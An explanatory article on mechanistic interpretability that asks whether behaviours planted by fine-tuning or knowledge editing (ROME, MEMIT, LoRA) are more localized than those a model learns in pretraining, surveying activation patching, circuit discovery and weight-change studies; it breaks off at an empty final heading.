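# Are mechanisms trained into a model more localized than the ones it learns on its own?

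## What does it mean to say that a behaviour is located somewhere in a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of this work begins with localization, which means identifying the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, such as naming the right city for a landmark or refusing a harmful request. Researchers also use the word for the result, as in "the localization of a fact in a model's middle layers".

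Checking a localization is difficult because developers design a model's training procedure, not the mechanisms it produces. Researchers therefore often train or edit a behaviour into a model and then test whether a method can find it. A planted mechanism is a behaviour, fact or circuit that researchers put in deliberately. A naturally learned mechanism is one that arose in ordinary pretraining, or in broad later training, without anyone aiming at it. Good results on planted mechanisms are reassuring only if naturally learned ones are about as easy to find. Naturally learned mechanisms may be harder to find if they take up more of the model.

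### The parts of a transformer

Most language models that researchers study in this way are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking its input from a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream, and adding its output back to that vector. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

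A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information between token positions. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, a head can carry information from "Needle" to the final "of", where the model has to produce the next word. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each uses only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or tens of thousands. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the activations of the block's neurons, and the block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

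Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole arrangement for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after the layer and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention heads have made their contribution. Because everything is a sum, researchers can take out or replace the contribution of a single head or MLP block and leave the other terms to be computed as usual.

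A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, and after training they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the prompt. Training and editing change weights, while most localization methods work on activations.

### How training and editing change the weights

Pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large and general body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts with known correct answers, raising the probability of those answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference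 to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. Narrow fine-tuning trains a finished model further on data about one topic or behaviour, and is a common way to plant a mechanism.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to selected matrices. If W is an original matrix, the adapted one is W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. With r = 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. The adapter then computes one number, which measures how far the input points in the direction of A, and adds B multiplied by that number to the output.

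A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one adapter for it has only 24,576 trainable numbers. However, the product BA is the same size as W, so merging it into W generally changes all 151 million entries slightly.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly so that it outputs a different fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject retrieves a vector carrying the subject's properties. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes the retrieved vector that would lead the model to answer "Paris", then adds a rank-one matrix to the second matrix in a single layer so that the lookup produces that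 vector. The added matrix is chosen to disturb the other stored associations as little as possible.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the standard way of testing whether a component matters for a behaviour. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

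1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researcher saves the activations and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher spoils the information that the answer depends on, for instance by naming a different landmark or, in the variant called causal tracing, by blurring the subject with random noise. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
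3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its saved clean value. The rest of the computation proceeds normally, and the researcher notes the probability of "Seattle" once more.

The researcher then repeats the patched run for every component of interest. To make the results comparable between prompts, it is usual to express them as a fraction of the damage that the corruption did:

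normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that restoring the component made no difference, and 1 means that it brought the answer back completely. Values can also fall outside this range; a negative value means that the patch made the right answer even less likely.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean probability of 0.923 and a corrupted probability of 0.001 for the Space Needle prompt. If restoring one MLP output raised the probability to 0.462 (a value invented for illustration), the normalized effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5, meaning that the component recovers half of the lost probability. If restoring an attention head raised it only to 0.010 (also invented), the effect would be about 0.01, and a researcher would probably ignore that head. The same formula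 works with other measures of the output, such as the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of a rival answer.

The components that activation patching locates depend on the pair of prompts used. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the sentence picks out the components that deal with the language, and may miss those that recall the fact. Components that work identically on both prompts in a pair do not show up at all.

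The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If two components can each supply the answer on their own, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting either one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, so the second test misses both. If the answer needs both components together, corrupting either one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so the first test misses them. Two researchers can therefore find different locations for the same behaviour without either having made a mistake.

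### From single tests to circuits

Few behaviours depend on a single component. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that carries out a particular task. Circuit discovery is an automated search for that subset, and its basic step is a test like the one above. The researcher chooses a task and a set of prompts for it, represents the model as a graph with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and looks for the part of the graph that the task depends on.

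Barez and colleagues describe how a widely used algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), finds a circuit. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal along each connection with a corrupted one and measures the change in the output. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and moves on to those further upstream. The remaining connections form the circuit. ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients, but it is less accurate.

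Researchers choose the threshold, and a higher one leaves a smaller circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest set of components that can produce the behaviour. A circuit's size is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated a behaviour is, unless we also know the threshold and how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces.

### Several meanings of "local"

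When researchers call a mechanism local, they may mean that it involves few weights, few components, few places to edit or few directions. Each of these counts needs a different measurement, and a mechanism can be local by one count but not by another.

Weight location refers to the parameters that training or an edit changed. If a researcher fine-tunes only the last two layers of a model, the change is local in this sense by construction, and comparing the weights before and after confirms it. The notion suits planted mechanisms much better than naturally learned ones. Pretraining changes practically every weight as the model learns many things at once, and no earlier version of the model lacks only the mechanism of interest.

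A behaviour's causal location is the set of components whose activations, when replaced, change the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", one neuron raises the score for "Prize" in response to the combination, and nothing else in the model matters. Such a behaviour would be extremely local, but they add that a real circuit is typically much messier.

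An edit site is a place in the model where changing the weights changes the behaviour. Suppose a researcher tries the same Space Needle edit in each layer of a 28-layer model. The edit sites are local if the edit works only in layer 10, but not if it works in 20 of the layers, regardless of where patching indicates that the model recalls the fact. Hase and colleagues distinguish localization, which identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, from editing, which changes components in order to change the behaviour.

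The remaining sense concerns directions in activation space. A model sometimes represents a concept as a single direction, so that moving an activation along it strengthens or weakens the concept. To find such a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers. They can then use the resulting vector to make the model more or less likely to refuse. For a fine-tuned model, they can look at the activation difference, which is its internal activation minus the original model's on the same input. If the differences on many prompts lie almost along one line, the change is low-rank, meaning that it occupies few directions. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only or complete representation of it. A direction can also have more than one meaning. *Interpretable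 sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that a rank-one adapter's single direction responds to several unrelated things, because everything the adapter learned has to pass through it.

A model can be local in one of these senses and spread out in another. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a large open model. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model, and each adds just one input direction and one output direction to its matrix. Measured by the number of directions, this is the smallest possible change to any one matrix, but it is made to 448 matrices across every layer, so no single layer contains the whole change. The researchers chose to keep the change this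 small because they thought the differences left by ordinary fine-tuning were too diffuse to interpret easily.

Conversely, a change can be confined to one layer but spread out by other measures. Full fine-tuning of a single MLP block changes only one layer but may use many directions. A ROME edit alters one matrix in one layer, but it still changes the input of every later layer, so patching can find causal effects in components whose weights the edit did not change.

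### Why researchers test on planted mechanisms

A localization method always returns some answer, and a wrong answer can look convincing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that it is often hard to tell faithful explanations of a network's components from merely plausible ones. One remedy is to test methods on a model for which the correct answer is known. Researchers can compile a simple program into the weights of a small transformer, force a network to adopt a chosen internal structure during training, or produce a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a known behaviour.

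These approaches provide different amounts of ground truth. Researchers know what each component of a compiled program does, and they know exactly which matrix a ROME edit changed. For a fine-tuned behaviour, they usually know only what the model was trained to do, not where the training put it.

Planting a mechanism also sets how hard the test is. Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on small toy models encourages methods that fail to generalize to realistic settings, and that circuit researchers have so far picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how difficult circuit discovery is in general. They do not mention locality, but a planted mechanism could plausibly be too simple because it is too localized. An edit to one layer, a low-rank adapter or a few thousand training examples on one topic might each produce a compact mechanism that broad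 training would not, and a method that finds it might find little in an ordinary model.

This worry holds only if planted mechanisms are more local than naturally learned ones and the methods perform better on them for that reason. Both are empirical claims, and whether they are true can depend on the sense of "local" and on the method. For instance, a rank-one adapter in every layer could be easy to find by searching for one dominant direction but hard to find by searching for the responsible layer.

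## How concentrated are the changes that fine-tuning and knowledge editing make?

Researchers can directly measure where a planted mechanism sits in a model's weights by subtracting the weights before training from the weights afterwards. Studies usually find that ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer by a small amount, so the change is not local. Two well-known results are weaker evidence of locality than they look: a few thousand weights can carry most of what fine-tuning taught a model, and reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights unchanged. Knowledge editing changes a model in one place, but only because the editor chooses that place.

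### Early work on BERT

Much of the early research on fine-tuning used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing the grammar of a sentence. They then compared each layer's activations, rather than its weights, between the original and fine-tuned models. In each model, they calculated how similar the activations of 5,000 sampled tokens were to one another, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Only the top few layers differed much from the original after fine-tuning on the first two tasks, but after fine-tuning on parsing, the difference began at about layer 5.

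*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports a similar result for attention patterns, which changed most in the last two layers on every task but one. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found a correlation above 0.5 between the upper layers' representations before and after fine-tuning, so even these layers kept much of their original structure.

This evidence doesn't show which weights changed, because small weight changes low in the model can build up along the residual stream into a large activation difference near the top. Merchant and colleagues also froze some layers and trained the rest, and found that the tasks with shallow changes needed few trainable layers. That makes the top layers a good place to edit for those tasks, but training all the layers may still change the lower ones.

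Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted directions in the space of all weights. Instead of training every weight, they trained a short list of numbers z and set the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pretrained model and P is a fixed random matrix that turns the short list into a change to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest list that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough to learn to recognize paraphrases.

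The fine-tuning change is compact in the sense that 200 numbers describe it, but each number affects weights throughout the model. The directions are also random, so another random set would probably have worked as well. A low intrinsic dimension shows that the task is easy to learn from the pretrained starting point, but doesn't show where in the model the learning is located.

### How few weights are enough?

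Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weights that carries a fine-tuned skill. Their method, grafting, copies the fine-tuned values of a chosen set of weights into the pretrained model and leaves the rest at their pretrained values:

grafted weights = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

Here θ_ft and θ_pre are the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, γ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to copy and 0s elsewhere, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The aim is to find the mask that gives the lowest error on the task with a limited number of 1s.

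There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the researchers start with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. They let each mask entry take values between 0 and 1 and adjust only these entries, using about 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce the task error. Because the search is short, the final mask stays close to the initial one.

Grafting fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, about 0.01% of the model, onto the pretrained RoBERTa-base kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task in the larger-data setting. On a sentiment task, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned one 92.3%. On a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. With much less training data, a few tasks fell below the 95% threshold.

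The experiment shows that those 8,500 weights are sufficient for the skill, but not that fine-tuning stored the skill in them. Fine-tuning also changed the other weights, and those changes had effects. On single-sentence tasks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.5 percentage points after full fine-tuning but 2.5 points after grafting, so the changes that grafting left out had made the model's confidence less reliable. On two-sentence tasks, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave different labels for about one test example in seven.

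The experiment also does not rule out other sets of weights that would work, because the search returns one mask near its starting point and does not look for alternatives. Training only the biases (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs) reached almost the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues copied only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, the skill did not transfer. The same skill can therefore end up in different weights depending on how the model is trained.

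The result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, which is much more common in language-model training, they found no small mask that performed well unless they penalized the total movement of the weights. So a mechanism planted with a standard training recipe may not have the small set of important weights that grafting found in their models.

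Weights selected only for having changed the most did much worse than the optimized mask of the same size. How much a weight changes is therefore a poor guide to its importance, but most studies of weight location measure only the amount of change.

### Supervised fine-tuning, layer by layer

Measurements on newer models show little concentration by layer. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight released models with their instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Wang measured the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each matrix in a model, Wang divided the size of the change by the size of the original, then averaged these ratios within each layer.

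In Llama-3.1-8B, this relative change was 4–5% in every one of the 32 layers. It was 0.4–1% in Mistral-7B and 12–17% in Llama-3.2-1B, so it varied much more between models than between layers of the same model. Of the 339 matrices and vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, only two, both small bias vectors, were unchanged.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper pattern. In OLMo2-13B, the change to the attention matrices rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured absolute distances for attention alone, while Wang measured relative changes for whole layers. Even with the twofold rise, every layer changed substantially.

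To test what the layers do, Zhao and colleagues also swapped a fifth of them at a time between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B lowered accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing the middle raised it by 0.003. We can learn very little from differences this small about which layers matter.

Their training experiments were more informative. A low-rank adapter confined to an intermediate fifth of OLMo2-7B's layers scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for an adapter spread over all layers with about the same number of trainable weights. In OLMo2-1B, an adapter in only the top fifth scored 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. So the top layers were a poor place for an adapter, even though they changed most in ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that effective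 alignment is "architecturally localized", but their evidence is about which layers are best to train, and unrestricted training still spreads its changes across the model.

### How many directions does an update use?

An update can change every layer and still have a simple structure within each weight matrix, as a rank-one adapter does. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a number called a singular value, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. After full fine-tuning, practically none of the update's singular values is exactly zero, so researchers use approximate measures of rank, which can give very different results for the same update.

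Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Counting every value above 1% of the largest gives 100 directions. Another measure, stable rank, adds up the squares of all the values and divides by the square of the largest:

stable rank = (10² + 99 × 1²) / 10² = 199 / 100 = 1.99

By the count the update is spread out, and by stable rank it is almost a single direction.

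A real fine-tuning update can be more concentrated than noise and still be spread over many directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions and compared the update with noise, taken as the difference between two random initializations of the same model. The update had 97% of the maximum rank and the noise had 99.6%, so counting directions barely distinguished them. Stable rank separated them more clearly, at 9.7% of the maximum for the update and 43.6% for noise. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of squared singular values), compared with 0.6% for noise. Most of the update's energy was still in a long tail of weak directions. In a matrix with room for 1,000 directions, a stable rank of 9.7% would be 97, compared with 1 for a rank-one adapter.

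The pretrained weights themselves had a stable rank of 17.8%, so the fine-tuning changes were more concentrated. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between planted and naturally learned mechanisms in weight space. But the pretrained weights hold everything the model has learned, so they would use many directions even if each mechanism used few.

Concentration also did not depend on whether the model learned anything useful. Updates from instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code had almost the same stable rank in this model. Direct preference optimization produced nearly the same stable rank when Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random, which left nothing to learn from them. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with its word order scrambled. A few strong directions are therefore poor evidence that training added a compact mechanism. Altaf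 also examined 13 pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion weights, and found the same mixture of strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones.

### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after this stage, defining reinforcement learning broadly enough to include direct preference optimization. It found that reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, and summarized the changed part as 5–30% of a model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

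The changed weights were spread across layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix except the normalization weights, which hardly changed. The updates also had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank. But rank counts directions, and Altaf's comparison shows that this count is close to its maximum even for updates with a few dominant directions.

To test whether training the changed weights alone was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. The resulting models performed as well as the originals or slightly better, and all their weights matched the originals to within 0.0001. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

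Much of the sparsity seems to come from the data. The researchers found that supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91% of weights unchanged, while direct preference optimization on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Training requires smaller changes when the model already assigns the text high probability. This matters for planted mechanisms because researchers often plant them with documents or conversations that the original model would have been unlikely to write.

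In later work, *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found changes at every depth. Reinforcement learning changed the middle layers of 7-billion-weight models to a similar degree, but rarely changed the token embeddings or the output matrix. Supervised fine-tuning changed the output matrix considerably as well.

*PRISM* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with mid-training, a stage of broad further training on mathematics, code and science. In Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion weights, mid-training changed over 90% of the weights by at least 1%, and the relative change to the model was 0.175. Reinforcement learning changed about 4% of the weights that much, and the relative change was only 0.0003. This smaller change was not concentrated in one part of the model.

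Reinforcement learning also makes smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning when both use the same dataset size and number of steps. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative change 2.4 times smaller in one model and about 7 times smaller in another.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

Whether a weight counts as changed depends on how small a difference the researcher counts. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that a fixed limit is unreliable because weights differ in size, and counted any difference in a weight's stored value as a change. They found that 54% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, were unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues had found 77% using the fixed limit.

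With a stricter threshold, it can turn out that no weights count as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) required a weight to move by at least 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix, and no weight did in either of two reinforcement learning runs. By contrast, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of parameters changed in every fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, including the one trained with reinforcement learning.

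| Source | A weight counts as unchanged if | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | it moved by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | its stored value is the same | 36–92% |
| *PRISM* | it moved by less than 1% of its value | 93–96% |
| *What Broke & Why* | it moved by at most 1% of its matrix's standard deviation | 100% |

Developers usually store and run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding erases any change to a weight w smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate near 0.000001, and the usual optimizers move a weight by roughly that much per step. The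 weight would have to move in the same direction for about 80 steps before its stored value changed.

Training software commonly keeps two copies of the weights, one in bfloat16 and a more precise one in 32-bit, where small changes can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked both copies of a 30-billion-weight model. At each step, about 99.5% of the weights changed in the 32-bit copy but only 0.6% in the bfloat16 copy. The changes in the bfloat16 copy were still scattered across the model, and about 94% of the matrices and vectors contained at least one.

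Supervised fine-tuning can look just as sparse if rounding erases its small changes. In the first experiments, Altaf kept the weights in bfloat16 during training, and 77–98% of them never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

The changes that rounding hides can strongly affect behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 64 logic puzzles. One training step raised the accuracy of the 32-bit model from 17% to 84%, while the rounded model stayed at 19% for three steps. In that experiment, a dense set of tiny changes produced the improvement, and anyone inspecting only the rounded weights would have missed them.

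Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes updates look sparser, and they found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they deny that rounding is the whole explanation. Five training runs that started from the same model and used different data tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix (part of its attention heads), the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. They infer that the pretrained model influences which weights reinforcement learning changes. Some of this overlap might come from rounding too, because small weights need smaller changes to survive it and every run starts with the same small weights.

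Two models can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned mathematics from the same starting point, and found that their updates were almost orthogonal in every layer, so the direction of one update was almost no help in predicting the direction of the other. Two models can thus acquire a similar skill through unrelated changes, and the weight location found in one may not hold for another training run on the same behaviour.

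### Knowledge editing: the editor chooses the location

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, is the extreme case of a local change. It adds a rank-one matrix to a single MLP matrix, in a layer that the editor picks, so that the subject's vector k retrieves a new vector v.

The formula comes from a constrained least-squares problem. Let W be the original matrix. Let the columns of K be the vectors that it normally receives, and the columns of V the outputs that it should return for them. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that keeps the old outputs as close as possible to V while returning exactly v for the new input:

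minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

Write C = KKᵀ, which records how large the usual inputs are and how they are correlated. If W is already the best fit to the old pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers L changes this condition to

W′C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

Subtracting the first condition from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

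W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

To find L, multiply both sides by k and use the requirement that W′k = v:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

For a two-dimensional example of the edit, let C and W both be the identity matrix, so the original model returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the edited matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

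The edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But the edit also changes the outputs for inputs that partly overlap with k. For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (1, 1) to (0, 2).

ROME uses C to protect inputs that resemble the usual ones, at the expense of unusual ones. Suppose the two coordinates of the usual inputs tend to rise together, so that C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The same calculation then gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). This matrix still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but it now changes (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (1, 2) unchanged.

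The edit changes two of the matrix's four entries when C is the identity, and all four with the second C. In a real edit, the vectors that make up the added matrix have few zeros, so nearly every entry of the edited matrix changes. In GPT-2 XL, one of the models Meng and colleagues edited, that matrix has about 10 million entries, or 0.7% of the model's 1.5 billion weights. The edit is local by layer and by direction, but it changes far more weights than one of Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts.

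MEMIT, which Meng, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several neighbouring layers. In the 28-layer GPT-J, the researchers edited layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first computes what the residual stream after layer 8 must be for the model to give the new answer, and subtracts the current residual stream to find the gap. It then edits the layers in order, recalculating the gap between updates. The update to layer 3 is meant to close one-sixth of the gap, the update to layer 4 one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest. If every update works as intended, each layer closes an equal share of the original gap.

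Within a layer, MEMIT chooses the update Δ by a similar least-squares calculation:

Δ = RKₑᵀ(C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of Kₑ are the vectors for the edited subjects, and the columns of R are the changes in output that this layer should make for them. MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones, whereas ROME forces each new output to be exact. The rank of MEMIT's update to a layer can be as high as the number of facts in the batch. An edit of 1,000 facts may therefore have rank 1,000 in each of six layers but change only those layers.

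With either method, the researcher knows before making the edit which weights it will change. This is useful for testing, but it doesn't show where fine-tuning would have put the same fact or whether the model originally stored it in the edited layer.

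## Does fine-tuning build a new mechanism or adjust one that was already there?

Suppose a model can already write insults, and researchers train it to do so whenever a prompt contains a code word. The training might add a few neurons that detect the code word and leave the ability to write insults where it formed during pretraining. The added neurons would be localized, but the mechanism that writes the insults might not be. A localization method that found only those neurons would do well in a test on this planted behaviour, even though it had missed most of what produces the insults.

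Most studies find that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built and adds a change, sometimes in a few neurons and sometimes as a slight shift in every layer.

### Wrappers around old capabilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose capabilities they had chosen. In their main experiment, they pretrained models to count letters, mostly the letter a, in artificial strings, and then fine-tuned them to count b. They planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving each string exactly one more b than a.

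A model can get these examples right by counting a and adding 1. This rule correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also wrongly gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's. Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining did well only on strings with the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old capability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), which here means "count a, then add 1".

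To look for the wrapper, the researchers deleted the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. When the model had been fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5–15 neurons was enough to revive its ability to count a's, and accuracy on the new task fell. The researchers could also still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on them. The wrapper is therefore causally very localized, but the counting happens elsewhere.

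They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, reasoning that a model should quickly relearn a capability it never lost. Models that had often counted b in pretraining relearned to count a within 100–1,000 steps. Those that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started out counting b. Retraining therefore gives only modest support for the wrapper explanation in the group where pruning revealed wrappers.

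Another experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers trained one model to stop writing plot twists and compared it with another that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Both put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the first model put them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. This suggests the first model had kept some of its ability to write twists, but it doesn't show that the change suppressing that ability was confined to a few neurons.

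### The same circuit with more heads

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a much larger model, Llama-7B, on entity tracking. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and later has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% of these prompts right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although neither was trained on the box task.

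A circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B matched the full model's accuracy when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. In the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same heads reached 72–73% accuracy, which is 88–89% of those models' full accuracy. Random circuits of the same size scored about 1%. The heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning. Some detect the position of the right object, others pass it on, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object.

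To find out what had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models. They ran Llama-7B on a prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads with those the fine-tuned model produced on the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the fetching heads alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This shows that the improvement is carried by those heads' outputs, but not which weight changes caused it. A head's output depends on its input from earlier layers, so weight changes in those layers could also have improved it.

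When the researchers repeated the circuit search in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had made entity tracking less localized, measured by the number of components. But entity tracking improved as a by-product of training on arithmetic, so the result concerns a naturally learned mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened. It may not hold for mechanisms that are trained in deliberately.

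### Small shifts in every layer

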